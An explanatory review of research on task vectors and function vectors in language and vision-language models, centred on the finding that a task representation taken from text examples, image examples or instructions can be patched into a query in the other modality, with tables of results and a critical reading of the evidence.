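# Cross-modal task vectors in vision-language models

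## Task vectors in language and vision models, 2023 to mid-2024

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and generates text. A user can set it a task with a written instruction, a few worked examples in text, or examples that contain pictures. A task vector is a list of numbers inside the model that encodes the task. Researchers can copy it while the model processes such a prompt and insert it into a separate run with no instruction or examples, and the model will often still do the task. Researchers described task vectors in language models in 2023. Luo, Darrell and Bar reported in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations* (2025, first posted in October 2024) that VLMs have them too, and that a vector taken from one modality (text or image) can work on a query in the other.

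### How a vision-language model handles images and text

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector. The sequence of vectors then passes through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. The vector that the model computes at a given layer and token position is called an activation. Each layer updates the activation by adding to it:

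$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the activation after layer $\ell$, $m_\ell$ is the output of a small network that works on each position separately, and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of attention head $j$, which moves information between positions. In a model that generates text from left to right, each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so information about the whole prompt can collect at the last token. The last token's final activation determines the probabilities of the next token.

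A VLM feeds images as well as text into a language model. *What matters when building vision-language models?* (Laurençon, Tronchon et al., 2024) describes the design of Idefics2, a VLM with 8 billion parameters. A vision encoder turns the image into a series of vectors. A projection maps these into the language model's input space and condenses them to 64 "visual tokens". The language model then processes the visual and text tokens as a single sequence. In an alternative design, extra attention blocks inject the image information at several layers inside the language model.

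Idefics2 uses late fusion, meaning that its developers connected a trained vision encoder to a trained language model. In early fusion, developers train one model on images and text from the start. The difference matters for task vectors because a late-fusion VLM inherits a language model that could already do tasks in text. Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, trained 457 models and found no inherent advantage for late-fusion architectures. Late fusion is still the traditional approach, but according to Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, early fusion has gained ground and becomes more attractive as models grow. The two groups use the term "early fusion" slightly differently. Liew and colleagues include models with a previously trained vision encoder if images enter at the first step of joint training,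 whereas the early-fusion models of Shukor and colleagues have no separate encoder.

### In-context learning and activation patching

A language model given the prompt "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Peru →" will probably continue with "Lima", even though the prompt doesn't say that the task is to name capitals and the model's weights don't change. Doing a new task from examples in the prompt is called in-context learning. The new input, here Peru, is the query. Few-shot prompting gives the model examples along with the query, and zero-shot prompting gives it the query without examples.

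The same behaviour could come from different internal processes. The model might compare the query with each example as it answers, or it might first condense the examples into a compact record of the task and then apply it. The main tool for distinguishing such possibilities is activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run of a model with one saved from another run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and overwrites one activation with the corresponding saved one. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, the activation carried information about the landmark. Repeating this across layers and positions shows where that information is located.

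A positive result of this kind shows that the patched activation is sufficient to produce the behaviour in the second run, but not that it is necessary. The result also applies only to the kinds of prompt tested. Patching one site at a time can miss effects that depend on several sites together. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) proves, for idealised cases with two sites, that single-site patching cannot detect some interactions between them.

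### A single activation that stands in for the examples

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) proposed in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* that in-context learning has two separable stages. The model first maps the set of examples $S$ to a vector $\theta(S)$, then applies the rule that $\theta$ encodes to the query $x$ without going back to the examples. Their prompts put an arrow between each input and its output, and the model must produce its answer at the last arrow, just after the query. They hypothesized that the first $L$ layers at this arrow compute $\theta$ and the remaining layers use it.

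In an ordinary run, the early layers at the arrow can draw on the query, so an activation saved there might contain part of the answer to that query as well as the task. To separate the stages for their test, Hendel and colleagues ended the first prompt with a dummy query, an unrelated input such as "Plum", and saved the activation at the arrow after layer $L$. (They also tried blocking attention to the query, which worked poorly.) The second run contained only the real query and an arrow, and they patched in the saved vector at the arrow, at the same layer. Since this run had no examples, the later layers could get the task only from the vector.

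They tested this on 18 tasks, including translating words, naming capitals, forming plurals and giving the next letter of the alphabet, in seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. They chose $L$ using separate development data, and the best layer was an intermediate one in every model. On average, the patched runs kept about 80–90% of the accuracy of few-shot prompting, while the same runs without the vector reached 10–20%.

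Individual results varied considerably around the averages. For country capitals in the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model, accuracy was 0.84 with the vector, 0.86 with few-shot prompting and 0.17 with neither. The gap was much larger for English-to-Spanish translation in the smallest Pythia model, where the vector reached 0.26 and few-shot prompting 0.76, and for converting uppercase letters to lowercase in GPT-J, where the vector reached 0.46 and few-shot prompting 1.00. Occasionally the vector did better than few-shot prompting, as when GPT-J had to give the next letter of the alphabet and scored 1.00 with the vector and 0.86 with few-shot prompting.

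These runs show that the vector is sufficient when the examples are absent. To test whether the model also relies on such a vector when examples are present, Hendel and colleagues left examples of one task in the prompt and patched in the vector of another. With examples of putting verbs into the past tense and a vector for the "-ing" form, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. For two other pairs of tasks, its output matched the patched vector's task 77% and 78% of the time. This is decent evidence that the later layers depend on what is at the arrow, at least when someone has put a strong signal there.

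They also generated 50 vectors for each task from different examples and dummy queries, and found that vectors for the same task clustered together. They then passed the vectors through the model's output layer to read them as words, a method known as the logit lens. In LLaMA 13B, the top words for the French-to-English vector included "English" and "translate", though neither had appeared in the prompt. This evidence is less consistent, since the same list contains "Mason" and "Santi", and the top words for country capitals in Pythia 12B were mostly single letters.

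All the tasks were simple and had one-token answers, and the work does not explain how a model builds or uses the vector. In mid-2025, *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* still called the mechanism poorly understood and conjectured that the vector is a linear combination of the examples.

The term "task vector" can be confusing. Hendel and colleagues use it for an activation, but they borrowed it from *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022), where it means a model's weights after fine-tuning minus its weights before.

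### Function vectors from selected attention heads

At almost the same time, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) found a related vector by a different method in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. They began with something close to Hendel's vector, averaging the activation at the last token over many antonym prompts. When they added this average at layer 12 of GPT-J during a zero-shot run, the model produced correct antonyms 24.3% of the time. To get a stronger effect, they looked for the attention heads that carry the task.

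First, for each head they computed its mean output over a set $P_t$ of few-shot prompts for task $t$:

$$\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

Next they made prompts $\tilde p$ with shuffled labels, in which each input stands beside a randomly chosen output. Such a prompt keeps the format and the vocabulary of the task but no longer shows a consistent rule. Running the model on it, they replaced one head's output with its mean from the good prompts and measured how far the probability of the correct answer $y$ rose. This is the head's causal indirect effect:

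$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p) = f(\tilde p \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

where $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the probability that the model gives to $y$. Averaging the effect over prompts and tasks gives each head a score. The heads with the highest scores form a set $A$, and the function vector for the task is the sum of their mean outputs:

$$v_t = \sum_{(\ell, j) \in A} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

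Todd and colleagues used only 10 of GPT-J's 448 heads, and 100 of the 5,120 in the largest Llama 2 model. In GPT-J, these heads attend mainly to the outputs of the examples, where one would expect to find information about the kind of answer the task calls for. The set of heads is the same for every task, and only their mean outputs differ.

They tested each function vector by adding it to the last token's activation about a third of the way through the model's layers. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over six tasks.

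| Model | Shuffled labels | Shuffled labels + vector | Zero-shot | Zero-shot + vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 39.1 | 90.8 | 5.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 32.5 | 90.7 | 6.7 | 57.1 |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 52.3 | 96.5 | 8.2 | 83.8 |

Todd and colleagues scored only queries that the model answers correctly when given ten examples, so these figures measure how much of the model's existing ability the vector recovers, not accuracy on all inputs. The zero-shot columns are the harder test because a shuffled prompt still shows the format and the kind of word expected next. On 34 other tasks, the zero-shot figures with the vector were lower, at 46.1% for GPT-J and 74.2% for Llama 2.

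The vectors also worked in contexts unlike the original prompts. When the antonym vector was added, GPT-J completed sentences such as "When I think of x, I usually" with the antonym of x in 61% of cases, compared with none without it. Adding a vector in late layers had very little effect, which suggests that the vector triggers further computation in the layers that follow rather than supplying the answer directly. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues later repeated the procedure successfully in newer models from the Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families and extended it to written instructions (*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, 2025).

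Todd and colleagues call Hendel's task vector a "cousin" of their function vector. Hendel's vector is the whole activation at one token and one layer, taken from a single prompt. A function vector is an average over many prompts and contains only the contribution of selected attention heads, which can be in different layers. Hendel and colleagues replace the activation in the new run with their vector, discarding what the model had computed at that position up to then, whereas Todd and colleagues add theirs to the existing activation.

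The choice between replacing and adding may matter a lot. In GPT-J, Hendel and colleagues got 68% of antonyms right by replacing the whole activation, while Todd and colleagues got 24.3% by adding an averaged one. Their word lists and prompt formats also differed, so this choice alone may not explain the gap. Given these differences, the weak result for whole-layer averages in Todd's experiments should not count as evidence against Hendel's method.

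### From language to vision

In *Finding Visual Task Vectors*, Hojel, Bai and colleagues (2024) looked for task vectors in MAE-VQGAN, an image-only model that fills in missing parts of a picture. The user sets a task with a two-by-two grid containing an example input, the matching output, a new image and a blank quarter. The model fills the blank with, for example, an outline of the object in the new image.

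Text models process tokens in order, which makes the last token a natural place to look for task information, but MAE-VQGAN does not process image tokens in sequence, so the information could be anywhere. Hojel and colleagues therefore computed the mean output of every attention head at every position for each task, then searched for a good set of places to insert these means. The search used REINFORCE, which samples many combinations of places, measures the error on ten images with known answers, and shifts towards the combinations with lower error. Because it tries many places at once, it can find effects that depend on several heads together, which Todd and colleagues' method can miss because it scores heads one at a time.

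With the means inserted, the model did at least as well with no example in the grid as it did when prompted with one. The error in brightening dark images fell from 0.685 to 0.458, and the error in colouring grey ones from 0.618 to 0.453. Picking out the main object improved only from 0.338 to 0.353 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which is within the variation between subsets of the data. Choosing heads by their causal scores, as Todd and colleagues do, gave 0.230 on that task. The comparison with ordinary prompting slightly favours the vectors, since they draw on many more examples than the single one in the grid. The best results required inserting the means into both the encoder and the decoder, so the task is not located at a single point in this model.

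Huang, Mitra and colleagues brought task vectors to VLMs in June 2024, in *Multimodal Task Vectors Enable Many-Shot Multimodal In-Context Learning*, to address a practical problem. Images use so many tokens that a model limited to about 8,000 soon runs out of room for examples. In their conference slides, images make up 93.4% of the prompt on VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs.

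Their method has three steps:

1. Run the model on many short prompts, each with a few examples, and average the output of every attention head at the last token.
2. Use REINFORCE on a separate set of examples to choose the heads in which to insert the averages.
3. For a new query, replace the outputs of those heads with the averages.

The main experiments used 400 examples to compute the averages and another 100 to choose the heads. On VizWiz, Idefics2 scored 31.3% zero-shot, 43.8% with eight examples in the prompt and 52.5% with the inserted averages. On OK-VQA, where the questions call for outside knowledge, the three scores were nearly the same, at 52.4%, 52.3% and 53.0%. Again the vectors drew on far more data than the prompts did, although the purpose was to fit more data into the same space. Huang and colleagues also adapted the earlier methods to another model, Qwen-VL, for comparison.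 Function vectors raised its VizWiz score from 35.2% to only 36.4% and Hojel's method raised it to 37.0%, while Huang and colleagues' own method raised it to 45.6%. In *Differentially Private Multimodal In-Context Learning*, Ngong, Reza and Near (2026) add noise to the averages to protect the people whose images went into them, and reach 50% on VizWiz, compared with 55% without the noise.

Hojel's and Huang's task vectors share a name with Hendel's and, like Hendel's, replace activations. But they consist of averaged outputs of selected attention heads, as in Todd's work.

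Neither project tested whether a task vector from one modality works in another. Hojel's model handles only images. Huang's VLMs handle both images and text, but every example and query paired the two, so the vector was always inserted into the same kind of prompt it came from. A model could pass all these tests with one representation of "name the capital" for words and an unrelated one for pictures of flags. Luo and colleagues examined this possibility in October 2024.

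## Patching a task from text examples into an image query, October 2024

In *Task Vectors are Cross-Modal*, Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024) gave a VLM examples of a task in text, saved the task vector and patched it into a run that contained only a picture. If the model represented the task in unrelated ways for text and pictures, the vector should be useless in the picture-only run. The 2025 version of the paper has a new title, reports the same main results and adds experiments.

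### The tasks and the procedure

The experiment needs tasks that can be expressed in both words and pictures, so Luo and colleagues built six. Two start from a country and ask for its capital or its currency. Two start from an animal and ask for its Latin name or the word for its young, such as "calf" for a dolphin. The last two ask for the colour or the flavour of a fruit or vegetable. A text example of the capital task is "Greece : Athens". The matching image example replaces "Greece" with a picture of the flag and keeps the answer in text.

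Luo and colleagues took the pictures from Wikipedia because they tend to show clear, typical cases, which makes recognition easier than it would be with everyday photographs. Each task has 30 samples for validation and 100 for testing, with the same split for text and images. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw five text examples at random and write them in a template that puts "Q:" before each input and "A:" before each answer.
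2. Run the model on this prompt and save the activation at the last delimiter, which is the colon after an "A".
3. Start a second run that contains only "Q:", a picture and "A:". Replace the activation at its last colon with the saved one, at the same layer.
4. Let the model generate one token and compare it with the correct answer.

In symbols:

$$h^{t}_{\ell,\text{txt}} = f(p^{t}_{\text{txt}})$$

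$$y_{\text{img}} = f_{\text{patch}}(x_{\text{img}} \mid h^{t}_{\ell,\text{txt}})$$

Here $p^{t}_{\text{txt}}$ is the prompt with text examples of task $t$, and $h^{t}_{\ell,\text{txt}}$ is the activation that the model $f$ computes from it at layer $\ell$. In the second line, $x_{\text{img}}$ is the image query and $y_{\text{img}}$ is the model's answer with the activation patched in. The patch overwrites one position at one layer, so later layers can still get information about the image through attention.

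The code that Luo and colleagues released saves the activation at the colon just before the fifth example's answer. That activation can reflect four complete examples and the input of the fifth, which serves the same purpose as the dummy query in Hendel's method. The formula above shows a single prompt, but the first version of the paper defines the task vector as a mean over sets of examples, and the code averages the activations from 30 prompts for each task, one for each validation sample. The patched vector can therefore draw on all 30 validation pairs, while the few-shot prompts in the comparison contain only five examples. Luo and colleagues note that vectors improve with more examples, so this difference probably gives patching some advantage.

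Most of the method comes from earlier work on language models. It follows Hendel and colleagues in extracting the task vector at a delimiter, replacing the whole activation and choosing the layer on held-out data. The Q/A template, the capitals task and the averaging over prompts follow Todd and colleagues.

The scoring code accepts a token if the correct answer starts with it, so for a capybara the first fragment of "Hydrochoerus hydrochaeris" is enough. Capitalisation must match, so a model that answers "Joey" instead of "joey" gets no credit.

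### Patching compared with prompting

Luo and colleagues tested three VLMs with 7 or 8 billion parameters. LLaVA-v1.5 is a late-fusion model that connects the vision encoder CLIP to the language model Vicuna. It cannot do in-context learning from image examples, so it appears only in the comparisons that use text examples. Idefics2 is also a late-fusion model, built on the language model Mistral. It was trained on documents that mix text and images, so it is better prepared for few-shot prompting. Mantis-Fuyu is an early-fusion model that has no separate vision encoder and instead uses a linear projection to turn raw image patches into inputs for the transformer.

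The best layer for patching was near the middle in the late-fusion models (15 of 32 in LLaVA-v1.5 and 16 of 32 in Idefics2) and later in Mantis-Fuyu (23 of 36). On most tasks, validation accuracy peaked sharply at one layer. On the two food tasks, it rose and then stayed high in later layers. Luo and colleagues suggest this is because there are few possible colours and flavours, so a patch close to the output can still produce a plausible one.

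The table gives the accuracy on image queries, averaged over the six tasks.

| Method | LLaVA-v1.5 | Mantis-Fuyu | Idefics2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image query alone | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Text examples, prompted | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Text examples, patched | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| Image examples, prompted | – | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Image examples, patched | – | 0.20 | 0.31 |

With the same kind of text examples, patching beats prompting by 14, 22 and 33 points across the three models. Much of this large effect comes from how badly prompting does. Always giving the most common answer among the examples would score 0.14, and prompting scores 4 points above that in two models and 5 points below it in the third.

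Prompting with text examples failed, for instance, on a picture of the French flag. The prompt gave five country-capital pairs in text, such as Peru and Lima, followed by the picture. Idefics2 answered "France" and then added a stray "Q:A: Italy". With the task vector patched in and no examples in the prompt, it answered "Paris". With neither the examples nor the task vector, it answered "France". Similarly, when shown a capybara in the Latin names task, the prompted model answered "Capybara" and the patched model gave the Latin name. In these cases the model evidently recognised the picture and knew the answer, but when prompted with examples it named what was in the picture instead of doing the task.

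A prompt with text examples and an image query still contains a usable task vector, because the image comes last and cannot change the activations at the text before it. However, the model mostly fails to apply the vector to the image. Luo and colleagues suggest that models don't usually handle prompts that mix text and images in this way, and later studies have proposed other explanations.

The failure isn't universal, however. For Latin names, prompting Idefics2 with text examples gave 0.41, close to the 0.48 from patching.

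In Hendel's text-only experiments, patching usually did somewhat worse than few-shot prompting. Here it does better, because few-shot prompting performs so much worse when the examples are text and the query is an image. Luo and colleagues describe the vector's advantage over the full prompt as "unique to this cross-modal case" in the abstract of their ICML paper, which is about right. When the examples and the query are all images, replacing the prompt with a vector lowers Idefics2's score from 0.43 to 0.31, although Mantis-Fuyu's rises slightly, from 0.18 to 0.20.

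The plain Q/A template doesn't explain the gap between prompting and patching. When Luo and colleagues repeated the test with the template that Idefics2's developers recommend, prompting scored 0.15 and patching scored 0.54.

### Compared with image examples

Image examples are a tougher comparison because the query is also an image, so the model doesn't have to connect two modalities. Luo and colleagues write that patching text examples beats the strongest image baseline by 8–13 points across all models. But their results show a lead of 8 points for Idefics2 (0.51 against 0.43) and 11 for Mantis-Fuyu (0.31 against 0.20). Mantis-Fuyu's lead is 13 points only over image prompting (0.18), which is not its strongest image baseline. LLaVA-v1.5 has no image baseline.

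The individual tasks matter more than this discrepancy. These are the results for Idefics2, with the score for always giving the most common answer in the first column of figures:

| Task | Most common answer | Text examples, patched | Image examples, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country-Capital | 0.00 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Country-Currency | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Animal-Latin | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
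| Animal-Young | 0.18 | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| Food-Color | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Food-Flavor | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.35 |

The average lead depends entirely on Animal-Young. Without that task, patched text examples average 0.48 and prompted image examples 0.49. On the two country tasks, image examples are clearly better. With only 100 test queries per task, the 4- and 5-point differences for flavours and Latin names could easily be chance. The vector was also built from more examples than the prompt contained. On their project page, Luo and colleagues more cautiously describe text examples as potentially "just as useful" as image examples, which fits the Idefics2 results better.

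With Mantis-Fuyu, by contrast, patched text examples still score higher than patched image examples without Animal-Young, 0.36 against 0.23. But Mantis-Fuyu learns poorly from image examples, so they are a weak baseline.

The column for the most common answer also shows where patching provides evidence of transfer. The evidence from flavours is weak, since patching scores 0.39 and always answering "sweet" or some other frequent answer would score 0.31. The capitals and Latin names are much more convincing, because repeating one answer never scores above zero. LLaVA-v1.5 follows the same pattern. Patching raises its accuracy from 0.02 to 0.31 on capitals and from 0.03 to 0.26 on Latin names, while its scores on Animal-Young (0.18) and flavours (0.31) equal those of the most common answer.

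### All four directions

Luo and colleagues also patched vectors from image examples into text queries, and ran both same-modality versions for comparison. The average accuracies were:

| Source of the vector → query | LLaVA-v1.5 | Mantis-Fuyu | Idefics2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text → text | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| Text → image | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| Image → text | – | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Image → image | – | 0.20 | 0.31 |

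Vectors from text do better than vectors from images on both image and text queries. In Idefics2, the difference is 20 points on image queries and 23 on text queries. Text queries are also easier than image queries with either kind of vector.

After accounting for these two effects, crossing between modalities hardly lowers accuracy. If crossing itself lowered accuracy, the two same-modality scores should add up to clearly more than the two cross-modality scores. The same-modality and cross-modality sums are 0.96 and 0.93 for Idefics2, and 0.54 and 0.56 for Mantis-Fuyu. This is arguably better evidence for a shared representation than the improvement over prompting, but it is only a rough check because accuracy is not a linear scale and the tasks vary. In Idefics2, the same-modality pairs lead by 0.13 on capitals, while the cross-modality pairs lead by 0.09 on Animal-Young.

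Luo and colleagues suggest that the vectors from images are worse because image examples require an extra step. To learn from a flag next to the word "Euro", the model must first identify the flag's country, and errors at this stage make the task vector noisier. In the first version, Luo and colleagues also mention that VLM training may be centred on text.

If the extra step is the problem, image examples should do better on tasks where the recognition has to happen in text. Luo and colleagues show three such cases, in which the query describes something that an image would show immediately. One query describes a logo as a letter P that looks like a pushpin. Given image examples of other companies' logos, Idefics2 answered "Mapquest" when prompted and "Pinterest" when patched. Prompting with text examples also gave the correct answer, "Pinterest". In the other two cases, the patched model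 correctly identified a cartoon character and a meme. Luo and colleagues report no accuracy figures for such tasks, so these cases illustrate the idea but hardly test it.

The recognition explanation does not fit Animal-Young well. In Idefics2, image-derived vectors score only 0.03 on image queries and 0.04 on text queries, whereas text-derived vectors score 0.62 and 0.54. Yet image-derived vectors reach 0.40 and 0.58 on the Latin names task, which also uses pictures of animals. The model can therefore recognize animals well enough to learn that task, so poor recognition probably isn't what stops it from learning to name their young. Perhaps the examples are ambiguous. A picture of a dolphin with the word "calf" could look like an ordinary label, because the picture doesn't indicate that the animal is an adult. Luo and colleagues did not test this. The contrast also comes from only one model,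 since Mantis-Fuyu does badly on the task even with text-derived vectors, scoring 0.09 on image queries.

A successful patch does not show that text and image examples produce the same task vector. Many different vectors could trigger the task, as long as each contains something that the later layers can use. On the same text queries, Idefics2 scores 0.65 with text-derived vectors and 0.42 with image-derived ones, so the two kinds are not interchangeable. Part of the difference could come from the layer, since Luo and colleagues chose one layer per model and image-derived vectors might work best at another. A successful patch also does not show that the model relies on such a vector when it answers an ordinary prompt with image examples.

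Another difficulty is that the text and image examples share their answers. A list such as Lima, Canberra and Seoul is nearly enough to identify the task, and the attention heads behind Todd's function vectors attend mainly to the example answers. The model might build similar vectors from both modalities because the answers are the same words, with the pictures contributing little. The six tasks cannot rule this out, since each calls for a different kind of answer. A vector that only meant "answer with a capital city" would be enough for a model that recognises a French flag to answer "Paris". Todd and colleagues found that the vocabulary of possible answers is not enough to reconstruct a function vector, but they tested only text. A stronger test would use two tasks with the same inputs and the same kind of answer, such as naming a country's capital and naming its largest city.

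### From a language model to its VLM

A late-fusion VLM may have kept the task vectors of its original language model. Luo and colleagues checked this by giving the same text examples to each VLM and to the language model it came from. They compared the resulting vectors using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity was 0.95 between Vicuna and LLaVA-v1.5 and 0.89 between Mistral and Idefics2.

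Mismatched pairs of task vectors had an average similarity of 0.58, so much of what the vectors share is unrelated to the particular task. According to the first version of Luo and colleagues' paper, this baseline comes only from Idefics2. Matched pairs are still much more similar. The comparison is between text-derived vectors in two models, so it does not measure how similar text-derived vectors are to image-derived ones.

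Patching the language model's vector into the VLM's run on an image query gave an average accuracy of 0.37 in LLaVA-v1.5 and 0.52 in Idefics2, compared with 0.32 and 0.51 for the VLMs' own vectors. The language model's vector thus works at least as well, even though that model has never processed an image. Almost all of the improvement in LLaVA-v1.5 came from two tasks, Animal-Young (from 0.18 to 0.33) and flavours (from 0.31 to 0.45). In Idefics2, accuracy on currencies rose from 0.40 to 0.58, but accuracy on capitals and Animal-Young fell slightly. These results are too uneven to conclude that the language model's vectors are better.

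Visual training seems to have left the language model's way of encoding these tasks largely in place and taught the VLM to represent images in a form the language model could already use. This would also help explain why text is the better source of vectors. But it can't fully explain the results, because patching text-derived vectors also raised accuracy on image queries to 0.31 in Mantis-Fuyu, an early-fusion model that Luo and colleagues describe as trained on text and images together from scratch.

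## Instruction vectors, decoded vectors and the tests added in 2025

### Vectors from instructions

Luo and colleagues also made task vectors from instructions instead of examples, using one short instruction per task, such as "The capital city of the country:" or "The term for the baby of the animal:". In their code, the prompt is the instruction alone, without the Q/A template, and the program saves the activation at the last token, the colon. The patching step is the same as for vectors made from examples. Idefics2 answered "A kangaroo" when given only a picture of a kangaroo, and "joey" when the instruction vector was also patched in.

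Instruction vectors help address the objection that vectors from examples might encode only the kind of answer, which text and image examples share. An instruction contains no example answers, yet its vector still transfers the task to an image query. But because instruction vectors come from text, they don't show how much the pictures contribute to vectors from image examples.

On Idefics2, the instruction vector was about as accurate as a vector from a single prompt with five text examples. The plain average of the two was 18 points more accurate than the five-example vector, and it varied less with the choice of examples. Luo and colleagues ignored letter case when scoring this comparison, since an instruction doesn't easily convey how to capitalise the answer. They think the instruction defines the task more generally, with less bias from the choice of examples, while the examples clarify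 the format of the answer. Averaging may also help by cancelling some of the errors in the two vectors. Davidson and colleagues found that instructions and examples use different attention heads in language models, which may be another reason the two vectors complement each other.

The tables have no baseline that puts the instruction in the prompt with the picture, which is how people normally use a VLM. When Idefics2 had text examples in its prompt, it often just named what was in the picture, but it might handle direct questions much better, since they are a standard part of VLM training. The results therefore show that an instruction vector works on the six tasks, but not that it works better than the instruction itself.

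The 2025 version adds a test with typos, made by swapping neighbouring letters within words. Average accuracy on image queries was 0.39 with the correct instructions, 0.37 after one swap and 0.35 after two. Individual tasks varied more than the average. After two swaps, accuracy rose from 0.58 to 0.63 on capitals and fell from 0.29 to 0.08 on flavours. Each task had only one instruction, so these changes may depend heavily on which letters were swapped. Even with the correct instructions, average accuracy was well below the 0.51 that example vectors reached in the main results, where each vector was averaged over 30 prompts.

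### Reading the vectors as words

Patching reveals what a vector does, but not what it contains. To examine the contents, Luo and colleagues applied the logit lens to Idefics2. For each task, they ran 100 prompts with different sets of five examples and saved the activation at the last colon after every layer. They then converted each activation into probabilities for all the tokens in the vocabulary:

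$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the activation after layer $\ell$, $\mathrm{norm}$ is the model's final normalisation step and $W$ is the matrix of its output layer.

For the capitals task, the most likely token in the early layers is usually "auf", which corresponds to the colon in Idefics2. In the middle layers it is a word such as "headquarters", and in the last layers a city name such as "Rome". Luo and colleagues call these the input, task and answer phases. For both text and image examples, the input phase covers roughly the first 50% of the layers, the task phase the next 40% and the answer phase the last 10%. They infer that the model first represents the colon, then compresses the examples into a summary of the task, and then carries out the task. The patching results fit this account, since the best layer for patching in Idefics2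 was 16 of 32, about where the task phase begins.

Luo and colleagues calculated the percentages from only three tokens at each layer: "auf", one word for the task (such as "capital" or "baby") and the correct answer. They rescaled the three probabilities to add up to 1, so the task word can dominate the graph even where the model gives it very little probability overall.

The logit lens also detects only information that the output layer can already read. *LatentLens* (2026) compares several ways of decoding visual tokens. In the lower layers of every model tested, the logit lens found interpretable content in fewer than 25% of visual tokens, while the paper's new method found it consistently across layers. This doesn't refute the three phases, because a colon is not a visual token, but it does mean that an early layer that decodes to "auf" could already hold some information about the task.

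The next table lists the three most likely tokens for each kind of vector, with "–" for tokens that are not ordinary words. The example vectors come from layer 18.

| Task | Text examples | Image examples | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country-Capital | headquarters, cities, city | headquarters, administr, cities | city, GU, vik |
| Country-Currency | currency, currency, dollar | currency, –, currency | –, –, – |
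| Animal-Latin | species, genus, habitat | species, genus, mamm | species, genus, – |
| Animal-Young | pup, babies, baby | young, species, scriptstyle | baby, babies, – |
| Food-Color | yellow, pink, green | green, yes, yellow | colors, color, colour |
| Food-Flavor | flavor, taste, mild | yes, none, anger | taste, tastes, arom |

"Headquarters", "currency" and "species" come first in the decoded lists for both text and image examples. Luo and colleagues point out that the model could instead have placed the image-derived vectors near meaningless tokens. However, the image-derived lists are noisier, and the one for flavours contains nothing about taste. The instruction for currencies also produces no recognisable word.

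The decoded words poorly predict whether a vector works. For Animal-Young, the top word from image examples is "young", yet that vector scored only 0.03 on image queries. The instruction vector for currencies decodes to unreadable text but scored 0.22, compared with 0.12 for always giving the most common answer. The Food-Color row suggests that the sources encode somewhat different things. Text examples produce the names of colours, which are possible answers, while the instruction produces the word "color".

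### Plotting the vectors

Luo and colleagues also plotted the vectors with t-SNE, a method designed to show high-dimensional points in two dimensions while keeping near neighbours together. They used 30 vectors for each combination of task and modality, all from layer 23 of Idefics2. The vectors mostly grouped by task, with text-derived and image-derived ones mixed in each group. The two food tasks were not well separated, perhaps because a food's colour and flavour are correlated. In a second plot, which used the activations at the example inputs (the pictures and words themselves), the points separated much more by modality.

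Part of this contrast is expected, because every task vector comes from a colon, whereas the second plot compares image tokens with words. But the shared colon can't fully explain it. In the first version of the paper, Luo and colleagues report that vectors for the same task from text examples, image examples and instructions start in separate clusters, then move closer across layers and finally mix. The 2025 plot omits the instruction vectors, although the project page still includes instructions in the accompanying finding.

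Since t-SNE receives no task labels, groups that match the tasks so well are unlikely to be an accident. But the width of the gaps between groups means little. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that any clearly clustered plot could also have come from data with barely separated clusters, because adding the same constant to all the squared distances between points doesn't change the t-SNE result. A large constant makes all the distances nearly equal but preserves their order. The paper also proves that when points are almost equally far apart, tiny changes in the distances can produce completely different plots.

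The plot is therefore decent evidence that a task vector's nearest neighbours tend to be vectors for the same task, whichever modality they come from. It can't show how similar the text-derived and image-derived vectors are. Their average cosine similarity would be more informative, but Luo and colleagues don't report it. They also plotted vectors from seven layers after the best layer for patching. Both the plots and the decoded words come from Idefics2, so this evidence doesn't extend to Mantis-Fuyu, their early-fusion model.

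### The tests added in 2025

Luo and colleagues retitled the paper in May 2025 and added several experiments. One uses ordinary photographs from VQAv2, a dataset of questions about images. VQAv2 mixes many kinds of question, so they chose three that recur across many images and treated each as a task: what kind of food is shown, what colour the man's shirt is, and what the man is holding.

The examples omitted the question, so the model had to infer it from the answers. For the text examples, Luo and colleagues replaced each picture with a detailed description generated by LLaVA-NeXT-34B, a much larger VLM. These are the accuracies of Idefics2 on image queries:

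| Method | Food | Shirt colour | Object held | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image examples, prompted | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Image examples, patched | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Text examples, prompted | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Text examples, patched | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

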